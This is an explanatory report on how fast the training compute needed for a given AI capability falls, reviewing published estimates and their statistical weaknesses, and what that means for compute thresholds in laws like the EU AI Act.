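# Algorithmic efficiency progress across AI capabilities and what it means for compute thresholds in regulation

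## What algorithmic efficiency is and why it matters for compute thresholds

Algorithmic efficiency is how capable an AI model becomes per unit of computation used to train it. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or training data, so that the same capability takes less computation to produce. This matters for regulation because several laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models carry extra duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, models trained with less computation than a fixed threshold will gain capabilities that once required more.

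Training compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a chain of imperfect correlations: more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and a large figure implies that the developer can afford to comply. Capability tests do worse on most of these counts. Algorithmic progress weakens the link between compute and capability, so it affects how long the filter stays useful.

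### Counting the computation in a training run

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold refers to the total across all chips over the whole training run.

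For language models a short formula usually gives a good enough estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use it for all 809 models in their dataset:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The factor of six in the formula comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Ten thousand A100s would need nearly five weeks for this at full speed, and longer in practice because clusters do not sustain their peak rate. The formula applies to dense models,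 which use every parameter for every token. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula should count only the active parameters.

Pre-training is the initial large-scale run in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is any further training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning for reasoning. Researchers compare the finished models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks.

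Sources disagree about which stages of training count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, while the preamble of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to give a firm current figure.

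### A better method shifts the curve

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots each model's ability against its training compute, with each step along the compute axis multiplying by ten. The points form a rising curve. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so models reach the same ability with less compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is the compute-equivalent gain.

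Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain formally. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C / f(C), where f(C) is the gain. With a gain of 4, a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^23. The gain is a function of C because it can vary with scale. When it does, the two curves are not parallel, and a single multiplier is right only at the scale where it was measured.

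*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the unit to compare post-training techniques on a common scale. Its method is to search published papers for cases where a smaller model with the technique outperforms a larger model without it, then compare the training compute of the two. If the larger model took 10^24 FLOP to train and the smaller one took 10^23 but scored higher, the technique is worth at least a tenfold increase in training compute on that benchmark, though the factor may differ on others.

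With the same training compute, a new method can reach an ability that the old one would have needed more compute to reach. That larger amount is the effective compute, which equals training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain relative to a reference date or method. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP by last year's standard. The figure means little without its reference point. Heim and Koessler give the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", where test loss is the prediction error on text the model has not seen. The figure also depends on testing the finished model, which is a real limitation for a rule meant to apply before training starts.

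The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" because it suspects that much of the measured gain comes from cleaner, better-targeted and synthetic data rather than new algorithms. The usual measurements cannot separate the two, but the distinction hardly matters for a compute threshold, because a model that needs less compute can fall below the threshold whether the saving comes from data or algorithms.

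### Cheaper chips and cheaper use

Two other trends also make AI cheaper, and neither changes the number of operations that an ability requires in training.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that gains in hardware and in algorithms multiply, so a fall in the dollar cost of training reflects both. They cite a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. By their own count, the FLOP needed to reach that accuracy fell by a factor of about 10. Better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of each chip also lowered the dollar cost.

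Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford a training run that reaches a compute threshold, while algorithmic progress lets them achieve the same ability with less compute than the threshold. A rough calculation illustrates the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives improvement rates of about 1.3× a year for hardware price-performance (the FLOP a dollar buys) and about 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million, based on rental prices they describe as optimistic. After three years of hardware progress alone, the run would cost about $3.2 million and still take 10^25 FLOP. With both trends, achieving the same ability would cost about $120,000 and take a twenty-seventh of the FLOP.

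The other trend is in inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model more efficient if it uses less compute for training or inference to reach the same performance. That definition is reasonable in general but too broad for a rule about training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two because its model of automated research depends on the compute used to run the AI researchers, not the compute used to train them. More efficient inference lets more people use an existing model, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train that model.

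Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made it harder to separate training efficiency from the cost of running a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, but made each answer substantially more expensive. Comparing only training compute makes this look like a pure gain, although users now pay part of the cost.

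### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached. Hernandez and Brown measured it by finding how little compute later designs needed to match the accuracy that a well-known image-recognition network had reached in 2012. Catch-up progress is in principle observable because the ability already exists, the models have release dates, and researchers can count or estimate their training compute.

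Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to reaching abilities that no model has yet reached. To measure it, researchers must estimate how far developers would have got with today's budgets and older methods. Epoch AI notes that data on released models cannot show how capable GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time. Researchers have to extrapolate from experiments, which are usually small.

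The two rates need not be equal, and the clearest reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it does not let a developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP reach abilities beyond what that run can produce. Followers also benefit from knowing that a capability is achievable, and sometimes from a published recipe.

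Mertens and colleagues find a gap of this kind in models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80–90% of the top scorers' performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, which leaves a modest role for better methods at the frontier. Yet the smallest compute that reached a fixed, rather low score on the same benchmark fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Because the result depends so heavily on which developers are counted, it is weak evidence for any particular rate, but it does support treating catch-up and frontier progress as different quantities.

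A regulator concerned with the spread of an ability needs the catch-up rate. Suppose a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The authorities then want to know how soon many other developers could train a model that does the same, and whether the law would cover those models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, separates two consequences of falling compute requirements. Dangerous models may fall below the threshold, which then has to be lowered, and developers may become able to train them on small clusters that nobody monitors. Both consequences are the same whether the saving came from a new architecture or from copying a stronger model. The frontier rate is relevant to when new abilities will arrive, which is a very important but separate problem.

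### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

If the compute needed for an ability falls by the same factor a every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / a^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. The halving time, the period in which the requirement falls by half, is 12 × ln 2 / ln a in months. Take an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today:

| Annual factor | Halving time | Compute needed after three years | A100 chips to do it in one week at full speed |
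|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | about 18 months | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | about 13,000 |
| 3× | about 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 2,000 |
| 10× | about 3.6 months | 10^22 FLOP | about 53 |
| 60× | about 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 1, in under two days |

At the start, the same job would take about 53,000 chips. The last row is best read as a warning about the formula. A rate of 60× a year may describe some stretch of recent history, but three years of it would put an ability that now needs a very large cluster within reach of one ageing processor, and nobody has verified that the rate stays constant for that long. The range of rates does reflect published estimates, which disagree widely. Barnett cites figures from 3× to 60× a year.

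The same formula gives how long it takes for the compute an ability requires to fall to a threshold. If a model first shows the ability at 10^26 FLOP and the legal threshold is 10^25, the compute required has to fall tenfold. That takes about five years if efficiency improves 1.6× a year, a little over two years at 3×, one year at 10× and under seven months at 60×.

If a law's drafters chose a threshold of 10^25 because models of that size had a particular ability, keeping that ability in scope means lowering the threshold about as fast as the compute needed for it falls. But the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even an unchanged threshold covers more models over time. A lower one would cover still more, many of them from smaller developers. The rate of efficiency progress also determines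 how often the threshold would need review. A legislature willing to wait until the compute needed for an ability fell to a quarter of the threshold would have about three years at 1.6× a year, fifteen months at 3×, and seven months at 10×.

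## Statistical estimates from published language models

Most estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves come from released models. Researchers collect each model's training compute, release date and some measure of ability, then estimate how much less compute later models needed to perform equally well. The data are easy to collect but poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, many benchmarks stop separating good models from better ones within a year or two, and successive models differ in size, data and method at the same time.

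Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from such data in two ways. They can fit an equation that relates ability to compute and time, then calculate the rate from its coefficients. Or they can choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through those models. Epoch AI calls these approaches "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph". Fitting an equation uses more of the data but can mislead if the assumed relationship is wrong. Drawing a line requires fewer assumptions but often relies on a handful of models.

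### A scaling law with a term for time

Several analyses of future AI progress rely on the figure of about 3× a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The dataset covers more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, with complete information on 231 of them. Most of the results come from about 200 papers, and the rest come from the team's own tests of 25 models. The paper measures ability by how well each model predicts the next token in two long-used bodies of text, a set of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. To avoid counting near-duplicates, the main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper.

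The equation starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the developer makes the model larger and trains it on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues published this one in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the prediction error, or loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B set the size of the errors from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

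Ho and colleagues then let parameters and data become more useful with time. A dataset of D tokens in year Y counts as D × e^(g_D(Y − Y₀)) tokens by the standard of a reference year Y₀, and parameters grow in value at a rate g_N in the same way. With these "effective" quantities in place of N and D, the formula becomes:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_t(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_t(Y − Y₀))

The new coefficients α_t and β_t measure how fast the two errors shrink each year when N and D stay the same. Dividing them by the exponents gives the growth rates g_N = α_t / α and g_D = β_t / β. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time in years is ln 2 / (g_N + g_D).

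Dividing the published coefficient α_t (0.004) by α (0.068) gives a growth rate of about 0.06 a year for parameters, and dividing β_t (0.036) by β (0.040) gives 0.90 for data. The two rates sum to 0.96, which corresponds to a halving time of about 8.7 months. When the researchers refitted the equation on many random resamples of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median, required compute falls by about 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×.

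This interval is too narrow because it assumes that the equation has the right form. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Several predicted about equally well but implied different rates. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months. Pooling the different forms gives 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5, which the abstract rounds to about 8 months, with a range of roughly 2 to 22. The rounded range is equivalent to about 1.5× to 64× a year, so a regulator who quotes "3× a year" from this paper should quote the range with it. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, found a bug in the paper's code, but Epoch AI reports that fixing it changed the numbers little.

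The estimate of total progress is also more reliable than the estimates of its parts. Neither α_t nor β_t differs significantly from zero. When one is high in a resample, the other is low, so their combined effect stays positive while the split between them varies. The study is therefore weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from better use of data, although the coefficients seem to show this.

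The equation assumes one constant rate for every level of performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes this as averaging over many thresholds, which requires a lot of data and a scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly. The essay also distinguishes how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model from how much less compute 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. Only the second is catch-up progress. The equation treats the two as equal, but they can differ if gains depend on scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they do.

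Ho and colleagues are cautious about long extrapolations for a similar reason. Their rate implies that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, yet no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Such a pair would be hard to find because early researchers did not train very large models. Still, the paper offers no compelling evidence that a developer could now match a very large model with a tiny one by applying every modern technique.

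The study is also limited because it covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began training models heavily to reason through problems. To test whether the pace of progress changed within the study period, Ho and colleagues let the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the other cut-off years showed little difference, and the test was too weak to rule out a modest acceleration.

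### Many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is quite different from the abilities that worry regulators. Benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics or coding measure those abilities more directly, but each can distinguish between new models for only a short time. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score near zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent models would both score near the maximum on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale.

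They use the fact that many models have taken several of the same tests. If model X beats model Y on an easy test, and model Z beats X on a harder one that Y never took, the overlap gives some idea of how far Z is ahead of Y. The equation that does this for all 1,324 scores at once is:

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. Each model has one ability and each benchmark has one difficulty, and the predicted score is 50% when the two are equal. The number s sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. The researchers fit all these numbers to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so they fix the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

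A single number summarizes a model's ability only crudely. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding test than their overall ability predicts, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. But the scale still predicts most scores fairly well, and it has no maximum, so researchers can keep using it as models improve.

To get from ability to efficiency, the researchers assume that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

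ability = k × ln(compute) + q

The slope k is how much ability rises for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and q is the quality of the methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δq / k).

Estimating k is difficult because developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimate it within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, which mostly separates the two effects. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time that were not distilled from others, q rose by 0.297 a year. The estimated efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year.

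Because k sits in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it matter enormously. With the same rise in q, a k of 0.20 gives about 4× a year and a k of 0.12 gives about 12×. Those are the values for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the researchers cannot explain why the newer family gained so much less from extra compute. Across the three families the range is from 1× to 50× a year. The paper also reports several other ways of handling the same data:

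| Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three Llama families, following the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from the three Llama families, following the models with the highest q | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together, following the most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models together, following the models with the highest q | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
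| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar ability | 10× | 2–400× |

The low figures have a known downward bias. They come from fitting one line through all models regardless of date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this fit attributes the gains from both to compute. As a result, k is too high, at 0.22, and the efficiency rate is too low. The interval is narrow because the fit includes more models, which does not reduce the bias.

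Adding the release date to the regression to separate its effect from that of compute gives an estimate of 20× a year, but the two rise together so closely that the data contain little information about how much each contributes. This regression attributes most of their combined effect to the date. Ho and colleagues therefore prefer the estimate within families, although it relies on only twelve models to find k.

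The estimate is 6× a year when it follows the most capable models and 9× when it follows the models with the highest q. The second group gives a better picture of the best available methods, because the most capable model at a given time may come from a developer with a large budget and ordinary methods. Including distilled models, and adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family, makes little difference to the main figure, which is then about 5× a year. A regulator interested in how fast other developers catch up has reason to prefer the estimate that includes distilled models, since those developers do distil stronger models, though outsiders often cannot tell which models were distilled.

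### Lines through the cheapest models

The direct comparison in the last row of the table doesn't use k. Ho and colleagues take a narrow band of ability and find the first model to fall in it, then look for later models in the same band that used less compute than every earlier one. If there are at least three, they fit a line to the logarithm of compute against time, and the slope gives the annual fall in compute. Across ten bands, the estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×.

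This method tracks the least compute that anyone has actually used to reach a given ability, which is closer than a fitted equation to the quantity that a threshold depends on. But individual model releases can distort its estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a fivefold gain each month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Ho and colleagues considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

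The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance target. In their earlier study, Ho and colleagues drew such lines for three models and got halving times of 14.9 months for the performance of Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that rates from image classification can vary about tenfold between an easy and a hard threshold. Easy targets tend to show slower progress because early models can reach them with a modest increase in compute, which leaves less room for later savings.

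Aaron Scher made this method the centre of an analysis in December 2025, which Epoch AI includes in its review of estimates. He argued that an intuitive method was preferable to an equation whose central parameter rested on twelve models. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, using only the more confident estimates, and ability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each minimum score he listed the models that set a new record for low compute and fitted a line through them:

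| Minimum index score | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
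| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | about 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 5.7× |

The median of these slopes is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted geometric mean of 57×, weighting each row by how much he trusted it and giving the last three no weight. The gap between the two figures comes largely from the row with a score of 45, without which the same weights give about 25×. The median is therefore the better summary here.

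Taking other studies into account, Scher himself estimated catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He had previously believed 3×, which he came to think was a mistake because it covered only pre-training.

One critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. The critic argued that both had used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so any later model of similar ability would look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 is indeed the first model in the row for a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. This apparent order-of-magnitude gain in efficiency did not come from methods discovered during that week.

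Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. Without Grok 3, the slope for a score of 45 was still more than 3,000× a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that the mean had fallen a lot for an analysis that removed only two models. The rerun shows that the two outliers did not create the whole result. However, a slope of 3,000× a year is still not a believable measure of progress, and the fact that it remained suggests that the problem is not limited to two models.

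Part of the problem is that the analysis keeps the lowest compute figure at each stage, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend while one that is too high usually drops out. An early version gave rates around 200× because of a few wrong database entries, which Scher then corrected. The dataset also has few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 counts as the first model to reach scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although smaller models had probably reached the lowest of these already. The trend lines for those scores start too high and probably fall too steeply. Missing compute figures for commercial models have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 could have been the first model in Grok 3's range, and if it used less compute than Grok 3, the line would have started lower.

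The same critic noted that developers may have trained later models more closely for these benchmarks, or that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Either would make a small new model look as able as a large old one when it is not. Scher accepted both as limitations. Ho and colleagues had partly tested for this by comparing models' abilities on benchmarks that leading laboratories report with their abilities on benchmarks the laboratories do not report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant, compared with annual growth of 0.55 units at the frontier. This suggests that targeting accounts for a modest part of the measured progress, though the test was small and would not detect a bias shared by both sets of benchmarks.

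The harder disagreement was over reasoning models. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so recent models got credit for long, expensive answers while the comparison counted only training compute. He considered reasoning an improvement in method, as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had been. He also thought the cost of running a model mattered little for catastrophic misuse, and cited a study in which a language model developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that today's economically useful tasks are a better guide, and that running costs matter for those tasks.

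Scher's choice is defensible for a training threshold, because a model that reaches a dangerous ability with less training compute stays under the threshold even if it takes a lot of compute to run. But developers can make the switch to reasoning only once, so if it produced much of the fall between 2023 and 2025, that rate may not continue. The compute figures also mostly leave out post-training. Scher guessed that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of these models, but for some, such as Grok 4, it was large.

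Scher and the critic ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress, and both forecast how little compute a model would need by 29 September 2026 to score 65. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9. Scher expected some model to reach 65 a year later with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. The critic expected about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a nearly thirteenfold reduction, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

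The date has passed, but the forecasts cannot be settled as written because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index. A score of 65 on the revised index may not mean the same ability as a score of 65 in 2025. To find out which forecast was closer, someone would have to run recent low-compute models through the ten tests in the 2025 version. A law that tied its threshold to a commercial index would have the same problem whenever the publisher revised the index.

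### Developers with better methods may choose different amounts of compute

Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrate a problem that also affects the fitted equations. The 2024 study assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had the same algorithms and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress much too high or much too low.

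He simplifies the scaling law by supposing that parameters are plentiful and that no error is irreducible, so that only data limit the model. In logarithms it becomes:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_t(Y − Y₀) − βε

The last term is new. Here ε is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than that year's average, which nobody outside the company observes. Leaving it out gives an unbiased estimate only if ε is unrelated to the amount of data the developer chose. But developers choose how far to scale after learning from small experiments how good their methods are, so the two are likely related.

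If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, perhaps because a strong engineering team produces both, gains from methods are wrongly attributed to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, β_t / β, is too low. It is also plausible that a company with excellent methods takes the lead with a modest training run and sees no reason to pay for a larger one, while a weaker rival spends heavily to keep up. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the rate too high.

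Whitfill tested how much this could matter by simulating data with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact size of these errors depends on how much quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

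He also gives some evidence that the estimate may be too high. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary only the data put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the estimated growth rate is too high by a factor of about nine. Because this error is in the exponent, 3× a year becomes about 1.13×, and the halving time goes from less than eight months to nearly six years. The compute needed for an ability would then take about nineteen years to fall tenfold, instead of two, and a fixed threshold would need very little adjustment for better algorithms.

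Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the gap has another possible explanation. Ho and colleagues point out that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and that the competing scaling laws have similar slopes within much of this range. Their coefficients imply that loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in experiments in 2020. A small exponent can therefore appear without any selection, so the factor of nine is more useful as a sign of how vulnerable the estimate is than as a correction to apply to it.

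The objection largely doesn't apply to the estimate of k within Llama families, because the models in a family share their methods, but it fully applies to the regression that gave 20× a year. Lines through the models that reached each score with the least compute involve no slope for compute, but they have a similar problem. If the first developer to reach a score used compute unusually inefficiently, the line counts the difference between two developers as progress over time. Separate lines for efficient and inefficient first developers would help, though few levels of ability have enough models for even one good line.

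Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which the researcher sets the compute or the algorithm. Researchers could also look for an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods.

### How the estimates combine

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of ability, the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper models time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Epoch AI lists the paper's efficiency estimate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 40×.

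Their model also suggests that these rates may not last, because it treats algorithmic progress as the result of spending on compute, which developers need to find and test better methods. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the three researchers derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms also improve more slowly. Under OpenAI's projections of its own compute, models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The researchers acknowledge that the experimental support for this is limited. Still, it is a reason not to write today's efficiency rate into a law for a decade, because efficiency improved quickly in years when spending on compute also soared.

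Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own earlier work and described the overall evidence as shoddy. He saw its main merit as the agreement among several different approaches that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. However, these approaches are not fully independent. Many use the same compute estimates and overlapping sets of models, and none fully captures gains from post-training.

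Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He does not derive this from a formula, and he says it might change from day to day. He has doubts about the estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs are not very different. Better data, distillation and gains that grow with scale may account for the rest of the improvement, though he is not sure they are large enough.

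A regulator could reasonably start from Ho's figure, because it covers post-training and accounts for each method's weaknesses. But the interval is too wide to set a timetable, since a tenfold fall in the required compute would take about seven months at its upper end and more than three years at its lower end.

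## Controlled experiments and training competitions

Experiments avoid the selection problem that Whitfill identified, because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces one component of a model, retrains the model with everything else unchanged, and measures how many times as much compute it needs to match the original's performance. That factor is the component's compute-equivalent gain. Researchers can't isolate this gain by comparing released models, because those usually differ in several ways.

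The drawback of controlled experiments is their small scale. Repeating a frontier training run dozens of times would cost far more than academic groups can afford, so they run ablations on models thousands of times smaller and have to infer what would happen at the sizes that laws cover.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They swapped the modern components of a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older ones, one at a time. For each version, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, and recorded the compute needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

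| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeping values in a stable range) before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
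| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Each of these changes was worth less than a doubling of compute, and their combined effect was smaller than the individual gains suggest. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55. When they also included the switch from the design that came before the Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9×, compared with a predicted 21.7×.

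Their explanation is that components work as a set. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than the original Model T did, so testing the engine that way would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Anyone who estimates total progress by multiplying gains from separate papers risks the same error. The combined figures are also not very precise. Gundlach and colleagues took them from lines fitted through models of several sizes, and comparing individual training runs changes 1.33× to 2.7× and 7.9× to 5.9×.

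Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With the measured 7.9×, these bring the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

### A gap that widens with scale

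The missing factor could come from methods that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual design for language before 2017, which processes text one token after another. Their LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's prediction error, as an estimate of the error that no model can remove, and fitted a line to the best result at each level of compute:

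Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The larger exponent means the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an adjusted error of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. On these fits, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

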